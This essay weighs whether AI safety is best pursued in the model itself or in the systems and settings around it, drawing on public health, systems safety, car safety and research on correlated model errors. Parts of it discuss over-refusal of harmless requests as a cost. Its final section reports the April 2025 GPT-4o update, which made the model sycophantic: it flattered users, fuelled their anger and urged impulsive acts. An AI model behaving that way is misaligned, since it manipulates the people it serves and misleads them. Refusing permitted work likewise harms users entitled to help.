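# The case for making AI safe at the model: where it holds and where it gives ground

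## What does it mean to make AI safe at the model, and why do critics object?

A general-purpose AI model, or foundation model, is a computer program that can write text and code, translate, interpret images and do many other tasks because it was trained on very broad data. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude models are examples. AI safety is the study of how to keep such models from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, errors, or behaviour that nobody asked for. Much of this work focuses on the models themselves. Researchers choose what a model learns from, train it to refuse dangerous requests, and test it for dangerous abilities before release.

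Critics think much of this effort is misdirected, because harm happens when someone uses a model in a particular setting, and the same output can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Many safety researchers accept much of this but still think the model is the best single place to act. The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly because "at the model" can mean at least three things. Telling these meanings apart requires knowing how a model gets from training to its users.

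### From training to use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the path into six stages. The developer, the organisation that trains the model, first collects and cleans data. It can already remove harmful material at this stage, including examples that contain dangerous knowledge. Pre-training comes next. For weeks or months, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run the data through a neural network, and whenever the network makes a mistake, the training algorithm adjusts the strengths of its connections, which are numbers called weights. When training ends, the weights make up the model, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter it.

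In post-training, the developer refines this raw model with smaller sets of chosen examples and with rewards for good outputs. The next stage is system integration, in which the developer joins the model to other software. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. Some of the added software blocks harmful requests or answers, and some, known as scaffolding, lets the model plan, use tools and carry out longer tasks. The last two stages are deployment, then monitoring and updating. A developer may keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight.

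A downstream modifier takes a model that someone else trained and trains it further, for instance on X-ray images. A deployer puts a model to use in a particular setting, as when a company builds a customer-service chatbot on another firm's system. Users come next, followed by the people their use affects, many of whom never use the system themselves. "Upstream" means nearer to the making of the model, and "downstream" means nearer to its use and to any harm that results. Each stage has its own kinds of protection.

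| Point on the line | Who acts there | Examples of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Data, training, weights | Developer | Removing dangerous knowledge from the data; training the model to refuse |
| The service around the model | Developer | Filters on requests and answers; access rules; monitoring of accounts |
| Further training | Downstream modifier | Fresh safety tests after the change |
| Product or workplace | Deployer | Limited permissions for the system; review by a person; rules for the sector |
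| The target of an attack | Whoever defends it | Email scanners; lists of known malicious web addresses |

### Three things that people call "model-level"

In the strict sense, making AI safe at the model means changing the model itself, through its data, training or weights. The protection is then part of the weights, so every copy of them includes it unless someone trains it out.

A looser use of the word includes safeguards that the developer runs around the model. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both use the same underlying model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). When a Fable 5 user sends certain requests about cyberattacks, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, Anthropic's software passes them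 to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also describes two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would not get the rerouting, because it runs on Anthropic's side, outside the weights.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also makes this distinction. It treats training models to refuse improper requests as one family of methods and automatically detecting suspicious inputs and outputs as another. It says that whether the training methods can be made reliable is an open question.

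The broadest meaning covers rules on the developer as a company. A law or a voluntary pledge can oblige a firm to test its models, report incidents, guard its weights against theft or publish a plan for managing risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts twelve companies that published or updated such plans in 2025. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the providers of general-purpose models and separate ones on the deployers of high-risk systems. Such rules may lead a company to change its model, but a company can fully meet some of them, such as a duty to report incidents, without changing the model's weights.

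The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, an essay that takes the critics' side on most points, shows how easily the three are conflated. It introduces "model-centric governance" as better testing, safeguards on inputs and outputs, and limits on access to weights, none of which alters the model. It adds changes to weights, training data and training code only later, under the same heading. The distinction matters because an objection to one of these practices may not apply to the others.

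### The critique

Writers on both sides still return to *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that, with a few exceptions, safety questions about a model are meaningless unless a setting is specified. They think the opposite assumption, that safety is a property of the model itself, is so common among AI researchers that hardly anyone states it. In their view, this assumption explains why companies spend heavily on attacking their own models before release (red teaming), why some advocates want to restrict open-weight models, and why policymakers look for a threshold of training computation above which a model counts as risky.

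Their leading example is phishing, the sending of emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. Language models are good at writing these, and in small tests of their own, Narayanan and Kapoor got persuasive messages tailored to a particular person using public information. But the text of a phishing email is ordinary. It might mention an urgent deadline on the recipient's project and ask them to open a file, as many honest office emails do. The malicious part is in the file or on the web page, and the attacker has no reason to show either to the model. A developer who wanted a model that never writes phishing emails would have to train it to refuse to write any emails, which would also block marketing and other legitimate uses.

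Critics argue that whether a text does harm depends on facts outside the conversation, and that the attacker decides which facts enter it. Training therefore can't teach a model to tell a harmful request from an innocent one when the two are worded identically. A developer who tries anyway will miss some misuse and refuse some harmless requests. Jailbreaking is a different problem, in which a user finds a trick that gets a model to act against its training. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that developers might one day fix jailbreaks, but that wouldn't stop the phisher, who doesn't need to use one.

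They find the same pattern in two other areas. They argue that information on how to make pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts of a biological attack are getting materials, growing cultures safely and spreading the pathogen. Most questions an attacker would ask concern biology in general, so a model that could never help an attacker would have to refuse all questions about bioengineering. Disinformation is even harder to prevent at the model, because true statements can mislead. The essay cites research on social media in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. A propagandist could have even a scrupulously honest model summarise real news stories, then add the misleading frame by hand.

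The essay's argument is narrower than its title suggests. It is mainly about misuse, a term it also applies to students who cheat on homework. The essay says the argument also applies, "though less strongly", to bias, accidents and several other failures, but it doesn't analyze those fully. It treats relying too much on a flawed model for legal or medical advice as a separate topic, and says that studying the model makes sense in that case.

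Narayanan and Kapoor admit exceptions even within misuse. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so it is important to train models to refuse such requests. Another exception is copyrighted text that a model has memorised. Their original example was intimate images made without the subject's consent, but they withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the subject consented. Many developers block all nude images, which Narayanan and Kapoor call a worthwhile trade, whereas blocking all emails would be hard to justify. So a developer can act at the model without knowing the context, provided that losing the harmless uses matters little enough. The dispute is then about how much is lost, which will differ from one kind of misuse to the next.

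Their first recommendation is to put most defences against misuse outside the model, where attackers use its output. For phishing, this means email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which work the same whether a person or a machine wrote the message. They also want anyone who assesses a model's release to measure marginal risk, the danger it adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. They report that open-weight models added little marginal risk in the automated discovery of software flaws but a substantial amount in non-consensual intimate imagery. Red teaming, in their view, should warn defenders early of what attackers will soon be able to do, so that they can prepare. Outsiders should lead it, because a developer that finds a misuse it cannot prevent must then admit that it is releasing the model despite knowing about the problem.

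Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is a criticism of safety that resides in the weights, but they are rather supportive of developer-run safeguards and rules on companies. They say that red teaming and training for good behaviour have their uses. They see a possible safety advantage in closed models because the developer can monitor requests and catch malicious users afterwards, which they consider technically far easier than building safety into the model. An analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account and may have the actual attack as evidence, while the model has only the current request to go on. They would like everyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They also say that developers ought, morally, to bear some of the costs that harmful uses impose on society, since downstream defences are expensive for everybody else.

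The critique draws on earlier research on fairness. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argued that computer scientists make an "abstraction error" when they treat fairness as a property of an algorithm, because it belongs to whole social systems such as criminal justice. In their example, a tool that scores defendants for risk comes with a guarantee about racial disparity. Judges follow the scores only some of the time, so the guarantee may fail in court even though the tool works as designed. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) extended this analysis to AI safety.

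Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) take the objection further than Narayanan and Kapoor do. Their paper, *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy), draws on systems safety, a branch of engineering that studies disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They point out that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, because the danger comes from how the components, the operators and the organisation interact. Under business pressure, Boeing suppressed many safety activities around a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 airliner, and argued to regulators that the subsystem's successful performance in a military tanker was enough evidence. The airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody had explained to the pilots, and fatal crashes followed. They argue that good scores on tests of a model's behaviour are necessary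 for responsible design but do not establish safety, even for foundation models.

This argument needs no attacker and no hidden information, so it applies to accidents as well as misuse. It is the full sociotechnical critique, which holds that safety is a property of the whole arrangement of people, institutions and technology. Kroll and colleagues also reject talk of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, or of risk from inventions that do not yet exist. Most safety researchers disagree with them on this point, and one can accept everything they say about components without agreeing with them here.

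### The reply, and the case it belongs to

Cullen O'Keefe, now Director of Research at the Institute for Law & AI and writer of the newsletter *Jural Networks*, replied directly to Narayanan and Kapoor on 2 May 2024 in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He thought they had made several important points and some incorrect ones. O'Keefe (2024) argued that safety is sometimes a model property in the sense that it sometimes makes sense to intervene at the model, while other interventions belong in the surrounding system or the setting of use. In his view, finding the right place takes skill, and blanket statements that rule out intervening at the model, or outside it, do not help.

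O'Keefe's reply is modest. It shifts the question from what safety is a property of, which Narayanan and Kapoor ask, to where it makes sense to do something about it, so both sides can be right. Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, from which Kroll and colleagues adapted their title, illustrates this. By their account, the car industry had blamed crashes on reckless drivers and treated them as a matter for drivers, traffic police and road builders, all downstream of the factory. Nader argued that responsibility ran through the whole of society, including manufacturers. People could want seat belts in cars without believing that road safety is a property of cars.

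Readers of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter in which Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeared, raised further objections in the comments. One wrote that the essay ran together two statements, that a model's properties are not enough to ensure safety and that they cannot create a danger. Another asked about a model that does something malicious without any request from its user, which would seem to be a fact about the model if anything is. A third took the essay's thesis to an awkward conclusion. If every application has safety requirements of its own that no ready-made model can meet, then every application needs its own model, at perhaps a hundred million dollars each. (That follows only if the requirements have to be met inside the model, and Narayanan and Kapoor would deny it.)

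According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, supporters of model-centric governance argue that action during training and release can reduce the risks of later use, especially misuse, and that this matters more as use spreads. Some add that certain outputs are harmful in themselves, so it is most efficient to prevent them while the model is being developed. The case has six premises when it includes the considerations that safety researchers usually add.

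1. Many products run on the same model, so one change to the model can protect the users of all of them.
2. The abilities that make a model dangerous come from its training, and the developer controls the training.
3. People use general-purpose models in far too many settings for anyone to assess each one. Almost a billion people now use such systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.
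4. The developer knows more than any deployer about how the model came about and how it behaves. Much of that information never becomes public.
5. Few organisations can train a leading model, since doing so from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A regulator can therefore hope to deal with all of them.
6. Some hazards are inside the model itself. The chief one is misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue aims or use means that its developer and users did not intend.

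From these premises defenders conclude that the model is the best single place to act.

The claim that acting at the model is "best" can be read in three ways. The weakest reading is that it prevents a lot of harm for the effort involved. The premises about reuse, the number of settings, the small number of developers and the developer's knowledge are all relevant to this reading. A stronger reading is that acting at the model is necessary, because some harm will occur unless somebody does it. The premise about misalignment is the main support for this, with some help from the one about training. The strongest reading is that acting at the model is enough. None of the six premises supports this reading, even if all of them are true, because an efficient and necessary measure can still leave most of the harm in place.

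The premises also favour different kinds of action. A single change can protect the users of many products only if it is made in the weights or in a service that all those products rely on. The small number of developers is a reason to regulate companies, whatever the rules require of them. If a hazard is in the model itself, the obvious remedy is to change the model, though a developer that does not know how may have to contain the hazard with safeguards outside the model.

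Hardly anyone in this debate defends the strongest reading. O'Keefe assigns some interventions to the system and the setting in which it is used, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends several layers of safeguards because each has gaps. The critics also see some value in work on models. Kroll and colleagues consider a model's tested properties necessary, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models should refuse to produce a few kinds of output. The two sides disagree about how much harm an hour or a dollar spent on the model prevents, compared with the same hour or dollar spent further downstream, and about which harms can be prevented only at the model.

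## What makes one point of intervention better than another?

Engineers, doctors and environmental scientists debated where to intervene in complicated processes long before language models existed. The debate about AI has borrowed two of their terms, "leverage" from the study of systems and "upstream" from public health. Both terms had slightly different meanings in their original fields, and those meanings support the case for intervening at the model less than the current ones do.

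### Leverage

Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist, wrote the best-known account of leverage in a 1999 essay, *Leverage Points*. She defined leverage points as places in a complex system, such as a company, a city or an economy, where a small shift can change a great deal, and she ranked twelve kinds. The weakest are numbers, such as tax rates and pollution limits. The size of a system's reserves, its physical layout and the length of its delays rank next. Feedback loops are stronger, both those that correct a change and those that amplify it. Flows of information rank higher still, followed in ascending order by the rules, the power to change the system's structure, the system's goals, and its paradigm, meaning the shared beliefs that the goals grow out of. The strongest is the ability to step outside any paradigm.

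Numbers rank last because changing them usually leaves the system behaving much as it did before. Information can do more, and one of Meadows's examples is a 1986 rule that made US factories publish their emissions of hazardous air pollutants. The rule set no limits or fines, but by 1990 emissions had fallen by 40%.

A change to an AI model could fall almost anywhere on this list. Adjusting how readily a model refuses questions about chemistry looks like changing a number, the weakest kind of intervention. But to the people who use the model, a refusal works more like a rule, which Meadows ranked much higher. Monitoring accounts for misuse adds a feedback loop, and a duty to report incidents changes who has information. Meadows ranked goals near the top, but she meant the goals of the whole system, such as a corporation's drive to grow, and training a model to have different aims doesn't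 change those. A critic who wants to change AI companies' incentives could cite her list at least as easily as a defender of work on models.

Meadows's list is weak evidence for either side. She came up with it on the spot at a meeting about world trade, called it tentative, allowed exceptions to the order, and offered no measurements to support it. She also thought that systems resist change more at the higher points on the list. Her idea of leverage therefore differs from the one in the dispute about models, which is harm prevented per unit of effort. Changing an industry's goals might do more good than any filter but still be a poor use of next year's budget, if the attempt takes decades and usually fails.

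Her essay also includes a warning from Jay Forrester, the MIT engineer who founded the kind of computer modelling she did. He had noticed that people often know where the leverage is but push in the wrong direction. An AI developer could make this mistake by having its model refuse far more often. If many users, including malicious ones, then moved to a rival with weaker protections, the developer would have been right that refusals strongly affect what people do, but would have made the harm worse.

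### Upstream

*A Case For Refocusing Upstream* (McKinlay, 1975) illustrates the word "upstream" with a story that McKinlay, a medical sociologist, heard from his friend Irving Zola. A doctor standing by a fast river hears a drowning man cry for help. He pulls the man out and revives him, then hears another cry, and another. He is so busy with rescues that he has no time to see who is upstream pushing everyone in.

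McKinlay's answer to the doctor's question was that the pushing was done by "manufacturers of illness", by which he meant companies and interest groups whose business produces disease as a by-product. His main example was the food industry, which spent billions of dollars on advertising and filled its products with sugar. He described a chain in which corporate activity encourages risky habits and those habits lead to illness. Medicine treats the illness, and most prevention tries to change the habits. McKinlay wanted laws aimed at the corporate activity, and thought one effective law might do as much as innumerable health workers. For instance, he suggested making cigarette companies pay three dollars towards health for every dollar they spent on advertising.

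That is a claim about leverage, and the story makes it look easier than it is, because the drownings have one cause and stopping the pusher would end them. McKinlay thought that corporate lobbying distorted health policy, but admitted that he did not know what to recommend about it. A cause can be upstream of a great deal of harm and still be very hard to change. In a 1998 paper, McKinlay asked for a better balance between downstream work and policies for whole populations.

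McKinlay's scheme is awkward for anyone who calls work on AI models "upstream". He regarded even preventive medicine as largely downstream, because it dealt with people's habits and left the companies alone. A critic can say the same of safety training. The developer's incentives, such as pressure to release before a competitor does, shape the model, and the harm comes later. On this view, training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a midstream intervention. Structural risk, the harm that comes from competition and incentives without any one system failing, starts further upstream.

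van Schalkwyk, Hawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Who the hell is upstream pushing them all in?*, argue that public health has itself lost sight of McKinlay's meaning. Writers now often describe people as falling into the river, which leaves out whoever pushed them. The authors would prefer to speak of a canal, since the same commercial interests help to build the hazard. They also cite the historian Robert Proctor on the tobacco industry, which presented the deaths from smoking as the result of many separate personal choices and moved attention away from its own decisions.

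This history should worry both sides. A developer that treats safety as a technical property of its model can avoid questions about its business. But "harm arises in use" is also a convenient belief for developers, much as it suited car makers to blame drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor don't excuse developers in this way, since they say developers ought to bear some of the costs of misuse. Critics who look for causes beyond the model have no obvious place to stop, because investors put pressure on the companies, and rivalry between states puts pressure on everyone. The river story is a good reason to look for earlier causes, but which of them to act on depends on what can be changed and what drawbacks the change would have.

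### A small change for everyone

In his 1985 paper *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations*, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose gave a more exact argument for acting early. He separated two questions that doctors tend to merge: why one person gets a disease when a neighbour doesn't, and why one population has more of the disease than another. He pointed out that if everybody smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies comparing individuals would lead researchers to conclude that lung cancer was genetic, because smoking would cause the cancers but couldn't explain who got them.

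Marmot's *Economic and social determinants of disease* uses the example of dirty water to show that the two questions can lead to different policies. A researcher who compares families within a village may find that those who boil their water have healthier children, and advise everyone to boil it. If the researcher compares villages instead, they may find that the healthy ones have a clean supply, and call for engineers.

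Rose also showed that most cases of a condition may come from people at low risk. In figures he used for Down's syndrome, mothers under 30 had a risk of only 0.7 in 1,000 births, but they had 78% of all babies and therefore about half of the babies with the syndrome. Mothers aged 40 and over had a far higher risk but accounted for 13% of cases. A programme limited to the high-risk group would have missed most cases.

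This is probably the best argument from public health for acting at the model. If much of the harm from AI comes from hundreds of millions of ordinary conversations, each with a tiny chance of going wrong, nobody will single them out for special protection, but a small improvement in the model would reach them all. The argument is much weaker if most of the harm comes from a few dangerous settings. Where the harm comes from may well depend on its type, for example whether it is bad medical advice or attacks on power stations.

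Rose acknowledged that treating a whole population benefits each person very little, so a small side effect can cancel the benefit. In one trial, clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug, seems to have killed more people than it saved, although fatal complications occurred in only about one patient in 1,000 each year. For a model, the side effect to watch for is the refusal of harmless requests. When the same model serves a large part of the world, refusals that each waste a minute add up to a great deal of lost time.

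Rose thought that many diseases would need both approaches for a long time, with priority going to the causes that act on everyone. Twenty years after his paper, Doyle, Furey and Flowers (2006) agreed in their review, *Sick individuals and sick populations*, that both were needed, and found that individual approaches had given the most deprived communities only limited protection. We can expect something similar with AI. The deployers least able to pay for safeguards may be the ones that most need them, and a protection in the model doesn't depend on their budgets.

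### What redesigning cars achieved

Cars are the best-known case of safety efforts shifting from the user to the product. Since the mid-1960s, around the time of Nader's book, the US government has set minimum safety standards for vehicle components. The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015) reports that a federal study found 31 technologies that reduce the risk of death. That study, Kahane's *Lives saved by vehicle safety technologies* (2015), used a statistical model to estimate their combined effect in the United States from 1960 to 2012. According to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*, the estimated total was 613,501 lives saved, more than 330,000 of them by seat belts.

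These large numbers show that the old view of crashes as a problem for drivers alone to solve was wrong. They are weaker evidence that the factory was the best place to act, because Kahane estimated what the technologies achieved without comparing it with what drink-driving laws or better roads achieved for the same money. His count also starts several years before the first federal standards, so it doesn't measure the effect of regulation alone.

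More than half of the total comes from seat belts, which do nothing unless somebody fastens them. American states began requiring drivers to wear them only in 1984, when New York passed the first such law. The car maker fits the belt, but its benefit depends on habits, laws and police downstream. A collapsible steering column needs no such help and works in much the same way whether the driver was drunk, tired or unlucky.

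Defenders of acting at the model would most like to copy that last feature, but it carries over only in part. The column works whatever caused the crash because the physics is similar each time, whereas the harm in a persuasive email depends on what is behind the link. Drivers also rarely try to defeat the column, since it protects them, while someone misusing a model has good reason to try to defeat its protections. The comparison works better for honest errors than for attacks, because a user who receives bad advice from a model would want better advice.

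### Objections from epidemiology and engineering

Epidemiologists call a cause "proximal", or downstream, if it is close to the illness, and "distal", or upstream, if it is far away. Krieger (2008), in *Proximal, Distal, and the Politics of Causation*, objects to these terms, arguing that they conflate distance in space, distance in time, level (a cell, a person, a society) and the strength of a cause. One of her examples, which Frakt takes up in *The Proximal/Distal Paradigm*, is tobacco. The company's marketing, the price of a packet and the smoke in the lungs all act at the same time, not one after another as "upstream" and "downstream" imply.

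AI has similar loops. Developers train new models partly on what they learn from the use of old ones, and deployers' buying decisions affect what developers build. A hospital that refuses to buy a system without human review is acting downstream of the current model, but its refusal can also influence how the next one is built.

Ross and Kendler, in *Proximal and Distal Causes in Medicine*, accept much of Krieger's criticism but would keep the terms "proximal" and "distal" for cases where they fit. An early, or distal, cause sometimes offers a single main point to act on. For example, it takes fewer government policies to discourage smoking than it would take medical treatments to address all the kinds of cell damage that lead to lung cancer. Ross and Kendler also cite evidence that limiting the marketing and availability of alcohol does more against alcoholism than treating individuals does,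 but they say distal measures are only sometimes better.

They add a case that the river metaphor leaves out, in which two causes run in parallel and neither works through the other, as genes and environment often do. Much AI misuse has this form. The model supplies the ability and the attacker supplies the intention, which usually doesn't come from the model. The choice of which to act on should depend on how much harm would remain if one of them changed and how hard that change would be, not on which one we call upstream.

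Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, objects instead that people look for danger inside a system's parts. She explains in MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson* that her field, system safety, began with the aerospace engineers who built American ballistic missiles in the 1950s. "Safety is a system property, not a component property," she writes in *Engineering a Safer World*, as quoted in *System safety engineering* (2014). She told the trade magazine Control that accidents in which no part has failed, the kind Kroll and colleagues describe, are becoming more common.

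The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose accidents Leveson investigated, shows how the same part can be harmless in one system and deadly in another. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. Some of its software came from an earlier machine, the Therac-20, which had at least one of the same faults but had hurt nobody. The Therac-20 had separate hardware that stopped a dangerous beam. The manufacturer left this hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. The Therac-20's long record of safe use was therefore evidence about the software and hardware together, though it was easy to mistake for evidence about the software alone.

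Engineers still have reason to fix components, since correcting the software would have prevented some of the overdoses, as would putting the hardware back. Leveson argues that they should first ask what the whole system must never do, and then work out from that what each part must and must not do. This analysis may well lead to a requirement on the component itself. Leveson (2026) says in *Safety-III* that the systems approach has significantly reduced accident rates, particularly in aviation, though she is judging a method she helped develop. The approach also relies on a defined context of use, which an aircraft has and a general-purpose model largely lacks.

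Leveson's argument implies that the benefit of a fix depends on the system around it. Repairing the fault in the Therac-20 would have saved no one, because the hardware already kept it from harming patients, but the same repair in the Therac-25 would have saved lives. Likewise, any estimate of what a change to a model prevents depends partly on assumptions about the protections around the model.

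### A worked example of cost and reach

An invented example shows how these considerations combine. Suppose 10,000 organisations deploy the same model, and each deployment accounts for an equal share of the harm. An upstream fix, made once by the developer, costs $5 million and removes 30% of all harm. A downstream fix costs $20,000 per deployment and removes 60% of the harm from that deployment, but only 40% of organisations adopt it. The 4,000 adopters spend a total of $80 million, 16 times the cost of the upstream fix, and remove 24% of all harm, less than the 30% the upstream fix removes.

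Now suppose the upstream fix can affect only a fifth of the harm, because the rest depends on facts the model is never given. It still removes 30% of that fifth, which is 6% of the total.

| Invented measure | Cost | Share of all harm removed | Percentage points removed per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream fix that reaches all harm | $5 million | 30% | 6 |
| Upstream fix that reaches a fifth of it | $5 million | 6% | 1.2 |
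| Downstream fix, adopted by 40% | $80 million | 24% | 0.3 |

With its reach cut to 20%, the upstream fix still does four times as much per dollar as the downstream one, but only a quarter as much overall. Its reach would have to fall to 5% for the two to be equally good value. So a defender who shows that acting at the model is cheap for what it achieves and a critic who shows that it can't reach most of the harm can both be right about the same case.

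The ranking depends on the example's assumption that harm is spread evenly across deployments. Suppose instead that half the harm comes from 500 deployments, and that a regulator can make them adopt the downstream fix. That would cost $10 million and remove 30% of all harm, or 3 percentage points per $1 million, which is more than the upstream fix with limited reach removes for the same money. Rose's case for treating everyone is weakest when harm is this concentrated, but targeting the 500 deployments requires somebody to know which they are.

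If the harm is again spread evenly, a government that wants to halve it can't do so with the upstream fix alone, because even a perfect version would remove only the fifth of the harm that it reaches. With the downstream fix alone, about 83% of organisations would need to adopt it, at a cost of $167 million. If the government buys the upstream fix first, and the two fixes work independently, about 78% is enough, and the downstream cost falls to $156 million. The $5 million spent on the model therefore saves $11 million downstream, but nearly all of the work still has to be done there.

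## How far does a change to one model carry into everything built on it?

The upstream fix in the invented example was good value because the developer paid for it once and 10,000 organisations benefited. The defenders' first premise is that the same holds for real models, since many products run on one model and improving it improves them all. But mistakes in a model spread to products in the same way, and some products get neither the improvements nor the mistakes.

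### One model, many products

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) call this homogenisation in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, the Stanford report that introduced the term "foundation model". They describe it as the latest stage of a long trend. In the 1990s, researchers began to use the same general learning algorithms for many tasks. After about 2010, they also used the same neural network designs. With foundation models, they came to share the trained model itself. By 2021, nearly all the best language-processing systems were adaptations of a few models such as BERT, which Google used in its search engine.

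*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) points out that foundation models take so many resources to train that developers need repeated use to justify training them.

Bommasani and colleagues thought that homogenisation gave extremely high leverage, because any improvement to a foundation model could immediately benefit the whole field. They also called homogenisation a liability, comparing a flawed model to a badly made part that goes into many cars or aeroplanes. Their warning applies to products that use the model "with minimal adaptation". A product may share fewer of the original model's strengths and weaknesses the more a company changes it.

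A shared flaw can also be hard to recognise. A company that sees it in only one product may mistake it for a quirk of that product. The model's developer might trace the flaw to the model by comparing reports from several companies, but Bommasani and colleagues found that companies had no automatic way to send the developer such reports.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, relied on the reuse premise when Germany, France and Italy proposed exempting foundation models from the EU's AI Act. Its *Protect the EU AI Act* calls these models a "single failure point" and argues that biased training data will lead to more discriminatory outputs whatever product developers do. That claim is too strong, because Bommasani and colleagues allow that people who adapt a model can suppress an inherited behaviour, provided they do so in each adaptation. The better argument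 is that hundreds of companies would have to repeat work that the model's developer could do once. The institute accepts that downstream companies must deal with the risks specific to their own uses.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A developer can retrain only its own model, so if models from different companies have the same fault, one company's repair won't fix it in the others.

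Copies of a single model tend to fail together. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten AI agents running on the same model forecast the answers to 50 questions. Across four families of models, the errors of same-model agents had an average correlation of about 0.68, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula for the effective number of independent forecasters is n / (1 + (n − 1) × r), where n is the number of agents and r is the correlation. Ten agents are therefore equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent forecasters. A market of ten honest agents was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one agent working alone.

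The evidence on different models is harder to interpret. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
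|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Some of this agreement arises because the models share a developer or architecture. When two closely related Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to a pair's agreement and sharing a base architecture added about 8, with the other measured features held constant. But models from unrelated companies also agreed often, and even more often if both models were accurate overall.

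Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead used a language model chosen at random from a varied set, around 20% got none. This suggests that an applicant whom one model ranks low can't count on a different model to rank them higher. The 20% figure doesn't measure unfairness, because some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job.

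Comparing models to random choice is a problem, though, because exam questions often include a tempting wrong answer that two models can both choose even if they have nothing else in common. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) re-examined the same two leaderboards using a statistical method that also estimates each item's difficulty. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) Most of the excess correlation shrank substantially, and some of it became slightly negative.

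Jo and colleagues don't conclude that the models are independent. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, even those appeared uncorrelated, because the method treated any question that every OpenAI model got wrong as hard. The correlation appeared only after they added models from other companies. A blind spot shared by the whole industry could be misread as difficulty in the same way, and Jo and colleagues say they can't tell whether the HELM results reflect a shared blind spot or hard questions.

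In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten sets of questions. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting the wrong answers were, then measured the remaining agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. They also measured how similar two models were by running their writing through a compression program, which saves more space when two texts share patterns. Agreement was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Some shared error seems to remain after the correction, though not very much, and this method would also miss a blind spot common to all 38 models.

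These results support the defenders' case because copies of one model share so many errors that repairing the model is clearly worthwhile. The case weakens to the extent that different models also share errors, because every developer then has to make the same repair, and one company's repair protects only its own customers.

Shared errors also weaken the popular downstream defence of having several models check each other. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems, then combined the programs by majority vote. Five programs voting together raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. That was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, and the share fell below 30% when all five came from the same model. Changing the programming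 language or prompt style mattered much less than changing the model.

These experiments all used exam questions, forecasts, CVs or code. None tested whether a protection that a developer trains into a model still works in the products built on it, so they are indirect evidence about safety.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, and accidentally made it sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says it endorsed harmful statements.

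OpenAI uses several reward signals in post-training, and its April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The update was also meant to improve the model's use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

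The update then generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update.

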